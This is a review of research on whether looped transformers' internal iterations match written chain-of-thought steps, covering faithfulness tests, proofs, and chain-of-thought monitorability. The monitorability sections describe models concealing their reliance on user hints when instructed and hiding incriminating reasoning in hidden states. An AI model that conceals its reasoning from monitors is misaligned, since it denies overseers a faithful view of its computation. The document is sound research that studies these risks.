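# Matching Written Reasoning Steps to Internal Computation Steps in Language Models

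## Written reasoning, hidden states and looped transformers

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. To solve a problem with several stages, it can write out intermediate results before its answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. It can also carry out the stages in internal numbers that never become text, which they call latent reasoning. An observer can read a chain of thought but sees latent reasoning only as long lists of numbers. Several research groups have therefore tried to pair the two, so that each written step corresponds to one step of the internal computation. If the pairing were reliable, a reader would also know what the network had computed and in what order.

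### How a transformer produces text

Most of this work concerns transformers, the network design behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer takes in text as tokens, short units such as a word, part of a word or a number. It turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer updates the list at every token position, and the updated list is the hidden state at that position.

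A layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and a small network called a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) then transforms each position separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying the internals of neural networks, write the hidden state after layer ℓ as

h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + Attn_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1}) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ),

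where h′_ℓ is the state after attention has made its addition. Each layer adds to the state, so the state at any depth equals the original embedding plus everything the layers have contributed so far. A result from layer 10 can therefore still be present at layer 30, whether or not any later layer uses it.

An output layer at the top of the stack converts the last position's hidden state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary (*Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, 2025). The system picks one token, adds it to the end of the input and runs the network again. Each run through the stack, called a forward pass, yields one new token.

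A single forward pass can perform only a limited number of sequential operations because the number of layers is fixed. In *Opening the Black Box*, a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026) identify this fixed depth as the main limit on reasoning without written steps. Writing out the steps gets around the limit because each extra token adds another forward pass. The text also stores intermediate results that the model can retrieve through attention.

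A model asked to compute (7+5)×2−4 might answer 20 at once, or it might first write 7+5=12, then 12×2=24, then 24−4=20. Once it has written 12, it needs only one multiplication to reach 24. But the model can still attend to the original problem, so it could compute 20 directly from 7, 5, 2 and 4 without using the written 12 and 24.

The fact that writing helps a model does not prove that the model uses what the words mean. Pan and colleagues describe experiments in which models solved some reasoning problems after producing only a row of dots, apparently because the dots gave them extra forward passes. The experimenters found that this worked well for problems that split into parallel parts, so dots cannot replace a chain of thought in general.

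### What could count as an internal step

In an ordinary transformer, the obvious candidate for an internal step is a layer. Pan and colleagues review studies of questions that require two facts in succession, in which early layers identify the intermediate fact and later layers use it to find the answer. For the sum, the hidden state would similarly contain 12 at one layer, 24 at a later layer and 20 at a still later one. But each layer has its own weights (the numbers the network learns in training), and ordinary training does not assign one operation to one layer, so several layers may share an addition.

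A looped transformer offers a more regular unit. It applies the same block of layers several times before it produces output, and one pass through the block is an iteration. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Auto-regressive Chain-of-Thought through Loop-Aligned Reasoning*, describe the process with a short formula. If x is the problem, then

e_0 = h(x), and e_t = f(e_{t−1}) for t = 1, 2, …, T.

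Here h turns the tokens into embeddings, f is the repeated block, and e_t is the hidden states at all positions after iteration t. The model takes its answer from e_T. Because f is the same at every iteration, it could implement a procedure such as "carry out the next operation", with 12 in the hidden states after one iteration, 24 after two and 20 after three. The formula does not require this, and the hidden states might contain nothing recognisable until the final iteration.

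Token-by-token generation follows a different rule, in which the model draws each new token z_i from a probability distribution that depends on the problem and on all the tokens already written:

z_i ~ P(z_i | z_1, …, z_{i−1}, x).

A chain of thought grows by one token per forward pass, and the earlier tokens don't change. A looped transformer recomputes the hidden states at every position in each iteration, while the number of positions stays the same. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2026) bases its definitions on this difference.

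In *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2024) regard chain of thought as a kind of loop that produces one thought token per iteration. A looped transformer updates many positions at once, so it can produce several latent thoughts in the same iteration. This makes it harder to match each written step to one iteration. The operations in (7+5)×2−4 have to happen in order, but for (7+5)×(6−2) one iteration could work out both brackets, while a written chain would normally use a separate line for each.

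Looping also saves parameters, the numbers a model stores. A block of k layers that runs L times has the parameters of a k-layer model but does roughly the computation of a model with k×L separate layers. Saunshi and colleagues trained small models to add as many as 32 three-digit numbers without written steps. On sums of 32 numbers, a model with one layer got 0.0% right, a one-layer block looped 12 times got 99.6%, and a model with 12 separate layers got 100%. Repeated layers can evidently replace distinct ones on this task, but the scores don't show what the hidden states contain during the computation.

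The remaining candidate is a thought vector. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduced it with a method called Coconut. At the end of a forward pass, the model feeds its last hidden state back in as the next input instead of choosing a token, so the sequence grows by vectors. During training, Hao and colleagues replace written steps, beginning at the start of the chain, with a fixed number of thought vectors per step.

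The counts therefore match by design, but the content need not, because training rewards the model for predicting the remaining text, not for preserving the removed step. Hao and colleagues do not intend the vectors to translate back into words, though they note that one can still apply the output layer to them for analysis.

### Loops that receive the prompt once, and loops that receive it every time

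In the formula e_t = f(e_{t−1}), the prompt enters only at the start. Other looped transformers receive it again at every iteration, which researchers call input injection. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) has perhaps the simplest version:

H(t) = Block(H(t−1) + H(0)),

where H(0) holds the embeddings of the prompt. The usual reason for the extra term is stability. Without it, according to *Per-Token Fixed-Point Convergence in Depth-Recurrent Transformers* (2026), the loop can drift away from the input over many iterations.

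In *Towards Looped Models Done Right*, Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026) compared the two designs, which they named after the models Ouro and Huginn. Their Ouro-style model runs a full stack of 28 layers four times and receives the prompt once. Their Huginn-style model has eight layers that encode the prompt, a 12-layer block that runs eight times and receives the encoded prompt before each run, and eight final layers that produce the output. Both designs store 28 layers and apply 112 in total, counting repeats.

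Huang and colleagues trained the second layout with and without injection to isolate its effect. Injection raised scores by 6.63 points on BBH-CoT, a set of reasoning tasks with worked examples in the prompt, and by 5.49 points on the programming test HumanEval+. It lowered scores by 3.60 points on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, and by 2.51 points on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. The benefit appeared mainly on tasks where a model has to keep referring back to the prompt.

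*Closing the Loop* (2026) found higher training loss (a measure of prediction error) with injection than without it. Four variants of injection all reached a loss of about 1.90 to 1.91, compared with 1.78 for the same model without injection. This does not directly contradict the gains Huang and colleagues reported, because the experiment joined prompt and state in a different way and did not test the models on tasks. It does suggest that the details of injection matter.

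Whether a looped transformer receives the prompt once or at every iteration affects what its hidden state has to contain. After one iteration on (7+5)×2−4, a loop that received the prompt once must still carry both the 12 and the unfinished "×2−4". A loop with injection receives the whole problem again, so it may need to keep only the 12 and some record of its progress. Someone matching steps who finds only a 12 would therefore have found the full working state in a loop with injection, but only part of it in a loop without injection.

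### Tools for examining hidden states

A vocabulary readout, often called the logit lens, ranks words by applying the model's own output layer to a hidden state from the middle of the computation. If "12" ranks first after the first iteration, the state contains something that the output layer can turn into 12. Barez and colleagues caution that intermediate states may have a different format from final ones, so a meaningless ranking does not prove that the 12 is absent. Some researchers train a translation for each layer to correct for this, but the training target is the model's final prediction, so the translations can hide intermediate results.

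A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property from hidden states, such as the value of 7+5. If it succeeds on new examples, the hidden states contain that information in a form the probe can extract. But a powerful probe may compute part of the answer itself. Given a state that encodes 7 and 5, it could learn to add them. One way to check for this is to train the same kind of probe on random labels and see how much worse it does. Even a probe that passes this check doesn't show that the model uses the information.

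To test whether a model uses a hidden state or a written step, a researcher can change it and observe what happens afterwards. Suppose the model also solves (7+6)×2−4, and the researcher copies the part of the hidden state that seems to hold 13 into the run on (7+5)×2−4. If the answer changes from 20 to 22, later computation depends on the contents of that part. The researcher can run the same test on text by changing a written 12 to 13.

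Interventions can also be hard to interpret. If a loop receives the prompt only once, copying the hidden states at all positions from one run into another makes the second run continue exactly as the first did, so the answer becomes 22 even if no state held a 13. If the answer stays at 20, the model may hold the same information elsewhere or reach the answer another way.

### Faithfulness

Faithfulness is the degree to which stated or decoded reasoning reflects the computation that produced the answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call an explanation faithful when it gives a simplified but correct account of what caused the answer. They require the conclusion to depend on the written steps and the text to disclose every critical cause. They also prefer sound logic but don't strictly require it, because a model can accurately report bad reasoning.

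Their example is a right triangle with short sides of 5 and 12 cm and a perimeter of 30 cm. If the prompt falsely hints that the sides add up to 32, a model may copy 32 into its last step without mentioning the hint. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) similarly describes reasoning as faithful when information passes from the prompt through the chain of thought to the answer, and unfaithful when some of it goes directly from prompt to answer. By this standard, the sequence 12, 24, 20 can be unfaithful even if the arithmetic is correct.

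A chain of thought can be faithful without matching the model's internal computation one-to-one. Barez and colleagues accept that it can still be informative about the computation without such a match. Matching is a stricter condition than faithfulness and concerns the order, content, use and completeness of the steps.

### Where one written step ends

Any such match also requires people to choose how to divide the text into steps. Yu and colleagues split arithmetic at the equals signs. This divides the example into "12×2−4=", "24−4=" and "20", so the first step contains the rest of the problem as well as the 12. Dividing the same line into tokens would give eleven units, if every number and sign is one token.

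Ordinary prose is harder to divide into steps. *TRACES* (2026) finds no agreed definition of a reasoning step and lists several methods in current use: splitting by token, sentence or paragraph, placing the breaks with special tokens or a measure of the model's uncertainty, and asking a model to split the text. Paragraph breaks are a common default. *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning* (2025) uses them but acknowledges that explicit validation of such choices remains limited.

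The choice of unit changes the number of steps considerably. In *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) divided chains of thought into paragraphs and labelled the kind of reasoning in each. About 82% of the paragraphs received exactly one label, which is decent support for using the paragraph as the unit. When they split 100 of the chains into sentences instead, they got about 1.63 times as many units. Their main findings about reasoning behaviour were similar under both methods, but a one-to-one pairing of written steps with iterations is more fragile, because a chain that matches ten iterations when split by paragraph would have about sixteen steps when split by sentence.

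The number of internal steps also depends on what is counted as a step. The two designs that Huang and colleagues compared both apply 112 layers, but counting iterations would give four steps for one and eight for the other.

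## What a one-to-one match would require and why it might make reasoning transparent

A one-to-one match between written and internal steps has to meet four requirements: order, content, use and completeness. Readers can use them to compare studies, which often test only one or two.

### The four requirements

Suppose a looped transformer solves (7+5)×2−4 in three iterations, and its written steps give 12, 24 and 20. For the steps to match in order, the state after iteration t must correspond to written step t, so 12 must appear after the first iteration, 24 after the second and 20 after the third. A model that already holds all three numbers after one iteration fails this requirement, even if its answer is right. Researchers also have to decide in advance which iteration and position to pair with each written step, because if they search every iteration and position for a 12, they will sometimes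 find one by chance.

An internal state matches a written step in content only if a decoder can read the step from the state without computing the step itself. A powerful probe can compute the step, and a decoder is more able to do so if it is large or also receives the problem or the correct earlier steps. The model's own output layer is less able to because it applies little more than a single matrix multiplication.

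For a state to count as used, changing it must change the later steps and the answer. If a researcher replaces the 12 with 13, the next state should decode to 26 and the answer should become 22. If the 12 was only a by-product, the answer stays at 20. If the answer becomes 22 but the next state still decodes to 24, the decoded steps would not match the computation that produced the answer. An answer of 20 is harder to interpret when the loop receives the prompt at every iteration, because the model could add 7 and 5 again and undo the edit.

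Completeness requires that all the information that determines the answer be in the readable part. One test reverses the previous edit. The researcher keeps the readable 12 and replaces everything else in the state with what the model holds at the same point in (7+6)×2−4. If the answer changes to 22, the model was using a number stored in the unreadable part. If the answer stays at 20, other unreadable information could still affect it. For example, a model might produce states that decode to 12 and 24 but answer 30 because the user had suggested 30. Completeness is therefore the hardest of the four requirements to establish.

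A short equation ties the requirements together. Let f be the repeated block, e the hidden states, D the decoder, and g the rule that turns one written step into the next. With steps divided at the equals signs, g turns "12×2−4=" into "24−4=". A match then means that

D(f(e)) = g(D(e)).

The equation means that running the block and then decoding gives the same text as decoding first and then writing the next step. If the first state decodes correctly and the equation holds in ordinary runs, the pairing has the right order and content. To meet the use requirement, the equation must also hold for edited states, such as one changed to "13×2−4=". If it holds regardless of what else the state contains, each decoded step depends only on the one before it, which gives completeness as long as the final answer comes from the same decoded sequence.

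### From matched steps to transparency

The case for transparency has four premises, one for each requirement:

1. Each internal step corresponds to one written step, in the same order.
2. The state at each step decodes to text that a person can understand.
3. Later steps and the answer depend on what that text describes.
4. Nothing else decides the answer.

If all four are true, a person who reads the decoded steps knows which intermediate results led to the answer, and in what order.

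Without the third premise, the decoded text could describe a sensible calculation that the model did not rely on. Without the fourth, it could be accurate but leave out the deciding factor. Even if all four premises hold, a reader can see only what happens between iterations, not within them. A reader can easily check the move from "12×2−4=" to "24−4=". But if one iteration takes a model from the text of an insurance policy to "this claim is invalid", the reader can see both steps but not the judgement that connects them.

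Researchers have made claims close to this conclusion about two training methods. Yu and colleagues write that RELAY, which trains each iteration to predict one written step, can "provide interpretable intermediate reasoning steps". Fan, Svete and Lee (2026), in *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers*, describe the result of their method, LOTUS, as a "transparent, CoT-aligned latent space" (CoT is short for chain of thought). LOTUS pairs each written step with a group of hidden vectors rather than an iteration. Both teams support their descriptions mainly by comparing decoded steps with reference steps, which provides evidence about content but much less about use or completeness.

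A full match would let a reader find where a model's reasoning went wrong. If a model answered 22 and its states decoded to 13, 26 and 22, the reader could see that the addition was wrong but the later operations were correct. Monitoring could also take less time, because the model would not have to generate every step token by token. Fan and colleagues report that LOTUS completes its reasoning phase 2.5 to 6.9 times faster than a model that writes its steps.

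People might also correct a single step by changing the 13 back to 12 and letting the model continue. In a written chain, anyone can do this by replacing the digit. Changing an internal state takes more than a decoder, because many states can decode to 12 and the person would need one that the next iteration handles properly.

These uses depend on the requirements to different degrees. A reader can find an arithmetic mistake even if the decoded steps omit some influences on the answer. Completeness matters much more for detecting deception, because the omitted influences may be the evidence of it.

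### The side-reading objection

The main objection is that when a researcher decodes 12 from a loop, the model never receives the decoded text. By contrast, a 12 that the model writes becomes part of the input to the next forward pass, so the reader and the model receive the same symbol.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) points out that in an ordinary transformer, information can travel from later layers back to earlier ones only through written tokens. When the model processes a new token, layer 5 can use attention to read the inputs that layer 5 received at earlier positions, but not what layer 30 produced there. A result from layer 30 can reach layer 5 only if the model writes it down, so a sufficiently long chain of sequential operations has to pass through the text.

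The written text is then part of how the model computes the answer, but the hidden states at earlier positions also carry information, and they can hold far more than the written tokens. One token from a vocabulary of 128,000 carries at most about 17 bits, while a hidden state consists of hundreds or thousands of numbers. A model could write an intermediate result such as 12 and still pass other information forward through attention.

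Each iteration in RELAY takes the previous hidden states as its input. One output head turns those states into written steps and a separate head produces the answer, so the written steps are not used to compute the answer. After training, an engineer could delete the step head without changing any answers. Fan and colleagues likewise note that LOTUS's latent steps "are never read out during answer generation". If the decoder misprinted 12 as 13, the model would still answer 20.

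The reply is that a translation of the model's internal state can be informative about the computation without taking part in it, because the model computes its answer from the state itself. RELAY's second iteration takes only the first iteration's states as input, so those states must contain anything that affects the answer. LOTUS computes its answer from its latent states and the prompt.

This reply is correct about the state as a whole, but the decoder may read a part that later iterations don't use. Yu and colleagues used hidden states of 256 numbers at each position. A linear decoder that scored 50 possible symbols from such a state would leave at least 206 independent directions in which the state could change without altering any of the scores. The next iteration could use all of these directions. Step supervision rewards a model for having a readable 12 in its state, but the model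 could keep one copy of the 12 for the decoder to read and calculate from another.

A designer could remove the objection by passing only the decoded tokens to the next iteration. The model would then be writing a chain of thought again, though possibly a whole step at a time. If the loop passes on its full state, only interventions can show whether the readable part matters.

### Why researchers worry about latent reasoning

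In a position paper, Korbak and colleagues argue for chain-of-thought monitoring, in which an automated system reads a model's reasoning and flags signs of misbehaviour. The paper's 41 authors include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute. They argue that such monitoring can work because a model may need to write down its reasoning on hard tasks and may tend to do so even on easier ones.

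They call the first of these the externalized reasoning property, meaning that when a task is hard enough, a transformer has to keep its intermediate results in the text it writes, which people can normally understand. They do not claim that the text is complete. A model could write harmless-looking reasoning and keep the incriminating part in its hidden states, and some harmful actions may need little reasoning. They recommend monitoring as one safety measure among several, which requires much less than a one-to-one match.

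Latent reasoning could undermine the argument from necessity, because looping makes each forward pass deeper and a looped model therefore depends less on written steps. For example, Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, a looped model from ByteDance, has 48 layers and normally runs them four times, so it applies 192 layers before it produces a token. Korbak and colleagues warn that models with enough depth in their hidden states might not need to put any of their thoughts into words.

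They ask developers to measure monitorability, publish the results and consider them before adopting a new architecture. They also suggest research on hybrid designs that keep some reasoning visible while doing the rest in hidden states. A loop with reliably readable steps would be one such hybrid.

### What has happened since the warning

Later tests supported the paper's case for monitoring. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors that read the chain of thought outperform those that see only a model's actions, and that longer chains are usually easier to monitor. It also found that frontier models are generally but not perfectly monitorable.

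The warning became more pressing in September 2026, when OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card*. It has a full chapter on monitorability, including an outside evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, the kind of disclosure Korbak and colleagues had requested. According to a passage quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on the LessWrong forum, OpenAI's standard tests showed lower monitorability than in earlier models. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, noted that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, co-wrote the 2025 paper and had warned against a race into unmonitorability.

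The reason for the decline is less clear. The Information reported in *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* that a technique that improved Astra's performance also made less of its thinking visible. Some researchers suspect that the technique is looping, but a more capable model may need fewer written steps whatever its architecture.

OpenAI's research suggests that both could contribute. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Wang, Low and colleagues measured monitorability indirectly, by how well a model reasons without writing and how well it can control what its chain of thought looks like. Unwritten reasoning improved with better text prediction in the base model and with some architectural changes. They call the measures imperfect but expect models to become harder to monitor as they grow more intelligent. In *Hillclimbing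 perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collected further evidence for the link with text prediction. The UK government's AI Security Institute also reports, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), that several properties that make systems monitorable are weakening.

Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026) report a more controlled test of looping in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*. They ran Ouro models, which loop before each token but also write a chain of thought, with four, six and eight iterations. In five of their eight tasks, the prompt gave the correct answer as the user's guess, and a second language model judged whether the chain of thought acknowledged relying on it. In the stress tests, the prompt also told the Ouro model to hide its reliance on the guess.

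Their score divides the share of successes in which the judge spotted the guess's influence by the minimum share that must have been due to the guess. Suppose a model gets 40% of its attempts right without the guess and 80% with it. At least half of its successes with the guess are then due to the guess. If the judge flags a quarter of all successes with the guess, the score is 25% divided by 50%, or 50%.

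When Wang and colleagues told the 1.4-billion-parameter model to conceal the influence, its score fell from 77.9% with four iterations to 41.8% with eight on logic questions, from 40.8% to 23.6% on science questions, and from 54.4% to 43.6% on engineering questions. Scores on the other five tasks were fairly stable. Changes in accuracy did not explain the pattern. However, the logic set had only 50 questions, and eight iterations is twice the model's default.

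Wang and colleagues also compared looped models with ordinary models of similar size or depth and found no evidence that the looped models were systematically less monitorable. This comparison is less precise because the models differed in training data and methods. Together, the results suggest that extra looping can make concealment easier on some tasks, but not that every looped model is harder to monitor.

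Researchers have also asked whether other forms of access could replace readable text. In *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026) trained monitors to detect when a model had changed its answer because of a hint. They compared models that wrote out their steps with two kinds that reasoned in thought vectors, one of which was trained so that each vector could be decoded into a written step. The most consistent monitor was a probe that used the hidden states at the answer and none of the steps. Monitors trained on text decoded from the thought vectors did about as well in mathematics but not in general question answering.

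This is encouraging for monitoring, but the behaviour was partly artificial. The released latent-reasoning models were less accurate in mathematics when given a correct hint, so Ferreira and colleagues trained them further to exploit hints. Their probe also needed labelled examples of the behaviour it was meant to detect. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) say that a key attraction of written reasoning is that it can reveal problems nobody anticipated, and a probe for one known behaviour cannot do this.

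Anwar and colleagues tried to make the text itself more informative. Their training method rewards a chain of thought for how much it reveals about the output beyond what the prompt reveals. They first trained a model to write shorter chains, which lowered its monitorability, and then applied their method. On a set of difficult science questions, it recovered 56.3% of the average loss in monitorability while keeping 80.2% of the reduction in length. A language model assigned the monitorability scores, so they measure how complete and readable the reasoning looked. Anwar and colleagues warn that readable text can look like a full account of a computation without being one, and the same caution applies to text decoded from a loop.

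Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) responded more directly to the concern about latent reasoning in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* They studied Coconut and CODI, two methods that use thought vectors. On two sets of logic puzzles, the models almost always gave the same answer when the researchers removed every thought vector, so those vectors fail the use requirement no matter how well they can be decoded. The models did need the vectors on arithmetic problems, where the researchers could recover a complete set of reference steps for 65% to 93% of correct answers.

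They also developed a way to find steps without knowing the reference solution, and checked each candidate by changing the prompt to see whether the decoded values changed as expected. This produced a verified chain for most correct answers but only a minority of wrong ones, which seriously limits the use of decoded steps for finding where a model went wrong.

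## Proofs that loop iterations can stand in for written steps

Saunshi and colleagues proved that a looped transformer can reproduce another transformer's chain of thought with one iteration per token, by describing weights that would do it. Other researchers have proved that a loop can carry out several steps for each token it writes, or solve a problem in far fewer iterations than a written solution has steps. A one-to-one match is therefore possible in principle, but it is often not the fastest way to use a loop.

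### One iteration for each written token

The theorem concerns an ordinary transformer that always writes its most probable next token. For a problem v of n tokens, call that token TF(v). The model adds it to the end of the problem and repeats, so the m-th token it writes is

TF^m(v) = TF^{m−1}(v, TF(v)), with TF^1(v) = TF(v).

Saunshi and colleagues prove that for any such transformer there is a looped transformer with

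Loop_m(v, #^m) = TF^m(v).

Here # is a dummy token, #^m is a sequence of m dummy tokens, and Loop_m runs its block m times. The block has a constant number more layers than the original transformer and a few more attention heads. The input includes dummy tokens because a loop cannot lengthen its input. They provide m blank positions, and each iteration permanently fills one.

To track its progress, the loop stores three numbers at every position: the position's own number, the number of the position to its left, and a counter that goes up by one per iteration. In binary, these add 30 entries to each hidden state for a problem and chain totaling 1,000 tokens. In iteration t, the block compares the position number with the counter, keeps new values only from position n+t onwards, and restores every earlier position to its value before the iteration.

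At the end of each iteration, a small network finds the most probable next token at each position and converts it to its embedding. An attention layer then moves each embedding one position to the right. The shift is necessary because a transformer's output at position n is its prediction for position n+1.

Suppose the original transformer solves (7+5)×2−4 by writing 12, 24 and 20, each as one token. Then m = 3, and the loop starts with three dummy tokens after the problem.

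| After iteration | First dummy position | Second dummy position | Third dummy position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | # | # | # |
| 1 | 12 | meaningless | meaningless |
| 2 | 12 | 24 | meaningless |
| 3 | 12 | 24 | 20 |

In the first iteration, the block predicts 12 at the last token of the problem, and the shift moves the 12 into the first dummy position. The other two positions receive meaningless values computed from dummy tokens. In the second iteration, the 12 stays fixed. The block processes the problem followed by 12, exactly as the original transformer would, and the prediction 24 moves into the second position. The third iteration produces 20 in the same way. The meaningless values do no harm, because no position can attend to positions on its right and later iterations overwrite these values.

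This construction meets the order and content requirements because the t-th dummy position holds the embedding of the t-th written token after iteration t. It also meets the completeness requirement if the prompt counts as readable, because the block discards its intermediate results at the end of each iteration. Only the prompt, the tokens so far and the counter affect later iterations.

Under the theorem, the loop copies the original transformer's chain of thought, including any unfaithfulness in it, so the loop uses its steps only if the original does. If the original writes 12 and 24 but computes 20 directly from the prompt, the loop also computes 20 without using 12 and 24.

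The construction also wastes computation, because each iteration recomputes every position to produce one token that is kept. Ordinary text generation processes only the newest position and reuses stored results for the rest.

### Several hidden transitions for each written token

Zhou and Lu (2026), in *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers*, study a model that runs its block L times before writing each token, so one token can stand for L steps of computation.

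They state their theorem for Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Take a machine that handles inputs of length n in at most t(n) steps and visits at most s(n) memory cells. Choose a whole number k ≥ 1 and a loop count L that grows no faster than s(n)^{1/k}. A looped transformer can then simulate the machine while writing

O(t(n) · s(n)^{1/k} / L)

tokens, where O(…) means "at most a constant multiple of". Its attention has to reach back over only O(s(n)/L) positions. A larger k reduces the number of tokens but requires more attention heads. At L = 1 the formula gives the cost of an earlier simulation without loops, so looping L times cuts both the written tokens and the attention window by a factor of L. The number of learned weights does not grow with n or L.

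The total computation stays the same because the model writes fewer tokens but runs its block L times for each one. It also stores as much data as before.

The proof first converts the Turing machine into one that keeps its data in queues. At each transition, this machine removes the symbol at the front of every queue, looks up a new state and new symbols, and adds those symbols at the back. Each iteration of the loop performs one transition.

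The difficulty is getting the right symbol to the right iteration. A transformer that generates text keeps a cache of attention data from earlier positions so that it doesn't have to recompute them. In Zhou and Lu's model each iteration has its own cache, so the second iteration at the current position can look up only what the second iteration stored at earlier positions. If the third iteration stored a symbol that the second one needs, the second cannot get it. Zhou and Lu avoid this by choosing the queue lengths to fit the loop. For a queue of length ℓ and an attention window of w positions, they require

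ℓ − 1 = L(w − 1).

Their worked example has one queue of length 7, with L = 3 and w = 3. Write q_m for the machine's state and σ_m for the symbol in entry m of its record. Transition m uses the symbol from six entries earlier:

(q_{m+1}, σ_{m+1}) = δ(q_m, σ_{m−6}),

where δ is the machine's lookup table. Before the model starts, the cache already contains σ_0 to σ_5, and the current token is (q_6, σ_6).

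| Current token | Iteration | Transition | Symbol used | Result | Written? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (q_6, σ_6) | 1 | 6 | σ_0 | (q_7, σ_7) | no |
| (q_6, σ_6) | 2 | 7 | σ_1 | (q_8, σ_8) | no |
| (q_6, σ_6) | 3 | 8 | σ_2 | (q_9, σ_9) | yes |
| (q_9, σ_9) | 1 | 9 | σ_3 | (q_10, σ_10) | no |
| (q_9, σ_9) | 2 | 10 | σ_4 | (q_11, σ_11) | no |
| (q_9, σ_9) | 3 | 11 | σ_5 | (q_12, σ_12) | yes |

Six transitions produce two tokens, and the results of the other four stay in the hidden states. A person could still read those results in this construction, because every iteration leaves the hidden state in the same format as a token's embedding. Each iteration corresponds to one of the machine's transitions, but the model writes only one token for every three iterations.

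The example also shows how an intervention can mislead. Suppose a researcher changes σ_7 as soon as the model computes it but leaves q_7 unchanged. The next two written tokens stay the same because nothing uses σ_7 until transition 13. Someone who checked only those tokens would wrongly conclude that the computation doesn't use the symbol.

The preloaded cache is a large assumption, which Zhou and Lu call an "interface assumption." They do not prove that a model processing a prompt in the normal way would store the right symbols in the right iterations. Their totals also leave out loading the cache. The tokens in their chain are machine states, which are much easier to pair with internal steps than English sentences are.

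Zhou and Lu report no experiments and label their remarks about real language models as conjectures. They conjecture that the number of written tokens may not measure how much sequential computation a model performs. They also conjecture that such computations may be hard for models to learn when L is large, because training on the next token gives no direct feedback on the hidden transitions.

### Solving a problem in fewer iterations than steps

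Both constructions make the loop follow a sequential procedure, but a loop can often do better by working on many positions at once. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which introduced Ouro, proves this for graph reachability, the problem of deciding whether a path of one-way links leads from one point of a network to another. Some links are in the prompt and others are in the model's weights.

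Let D be the longest distance, counted in links along the shortest path, between any two points that a path connects. Zhu and colleagues prove that a one-layer looped transformer can answer every such question in

O(1 + log₂ max{1, D})

iterations. If D is 8, then log₂ D is 3, so the loop needs on the order of three iterations. A written solution that follows the path one link at a time needs eight steps.

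The loop saves steps by joining paths. If the hidden states record every pair of points at most two links apart, the next iteration can combine these records to find every pair at most four links apart, and the one after that can find every pair at most eight apart. For an eight-link path from A to I, a written chain would establish that A reaches B, then C, then D, and so on up to I. In the loop, the third and fourth of these facts appear together, and the last four appear together one iteration later. The hidden states also come to contain many facts that are not in the written chain, such as whether E reaches G. A decoder could find every written step in the states, but the order requirement would fail.

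The theorem covers a much simplified transformer. Every position can attend to every other one, while in Ouro a position cannot attend to later ones. The input is the columns of a table of links, a threshold turns each entry into 0 or 1, and the hidden states need 2n entries for a network of n points. Zhu and colleagues say that the proof does not extend to the attention and normalisation in their own models. They also caution that the comparison counts only sequential steps, and that the loop could need much more total computation.

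Saunshi and colleagues prove a similar result for addition on a clock face and other operations with the same basic structure (finite groups). A one-layer block can combine n elements in about log₂ n iterations. A person adding eight numbers would normally write seven running totals. The loop adds neighbouring pairs in the first iteration, combines the pair sums into two sums of four numbers in the second, and gets the total in the third. It never computes the sum of the first three numbers, which is the second running total, so a decoder would have to compute that total itself.

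Even (7+5)×2−4 has a shortcut of this kind. While one part of the network computes 7+5, another could combine "×2" and "−4" into the rule "double it and subtract 4". The next iteration would apply the rule to 12 and get 20 without computing 24.

Trained models appear to find shortcuts too. Saunshi and colleagues trained a one-layer block on a task in which the model starts at the last letter of a 256-letter sequence, finds the previous place where that letter occurs, moves to the letter just after it, and repeats. With six iterations, the block got 99.5% of answers right on problems with 32 of these hops, where guessing would give about 25%. Six iterations are too few for one hop each, so the block must have learned to combine several hops in a single iteration.

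### Which problems favour looping and which favour writing

Xu and Sato (2025), in *To CoT or To Loop?*, explain the difference by drawing a computation as a graph, with one node for each operation and arrows from each result to the operations that need it. The graph's size is its number of nodes, and its depth is the length of its longest path. A chain of thought can work through the graph one node at a time, so it needs a number of steps proportional to the size. A looped transformer can compute all the nodes at one level together, so it needs a number of iterations proportional to the depth.

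The expression (7+5)×(6−2) has three operations but only two levels, because the addition and subtraction don't depend on each other. If every operation needs the previous result, depth equals size and this method saves no iterations. A loop could still save some by restructuring the calculation, as in the shortcut for (7+5)×2−4.

The loop gains speed but has limited memory, because it has to fit all its working data into a fixed number of positions. Xu and Sato therefore assume in their 2025 paper that the data a parallel computation must hold at any one time grows no faster than the length of the problem. In their 2026 comparison, they allow larger hidden states instead.

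They also compare looped transformers with chain of thought when both have the same small budget of (log n)^k iterations or steps. Looped transformers can then solve exactly the problems in TC^k, the class of problems that circuits of reasonable size can solve with about (log n)^k layers of gates, including gates that take a majority vote. Chain of thought can solve only problems in TC^{k−1}, whose circuits have fewer layers.

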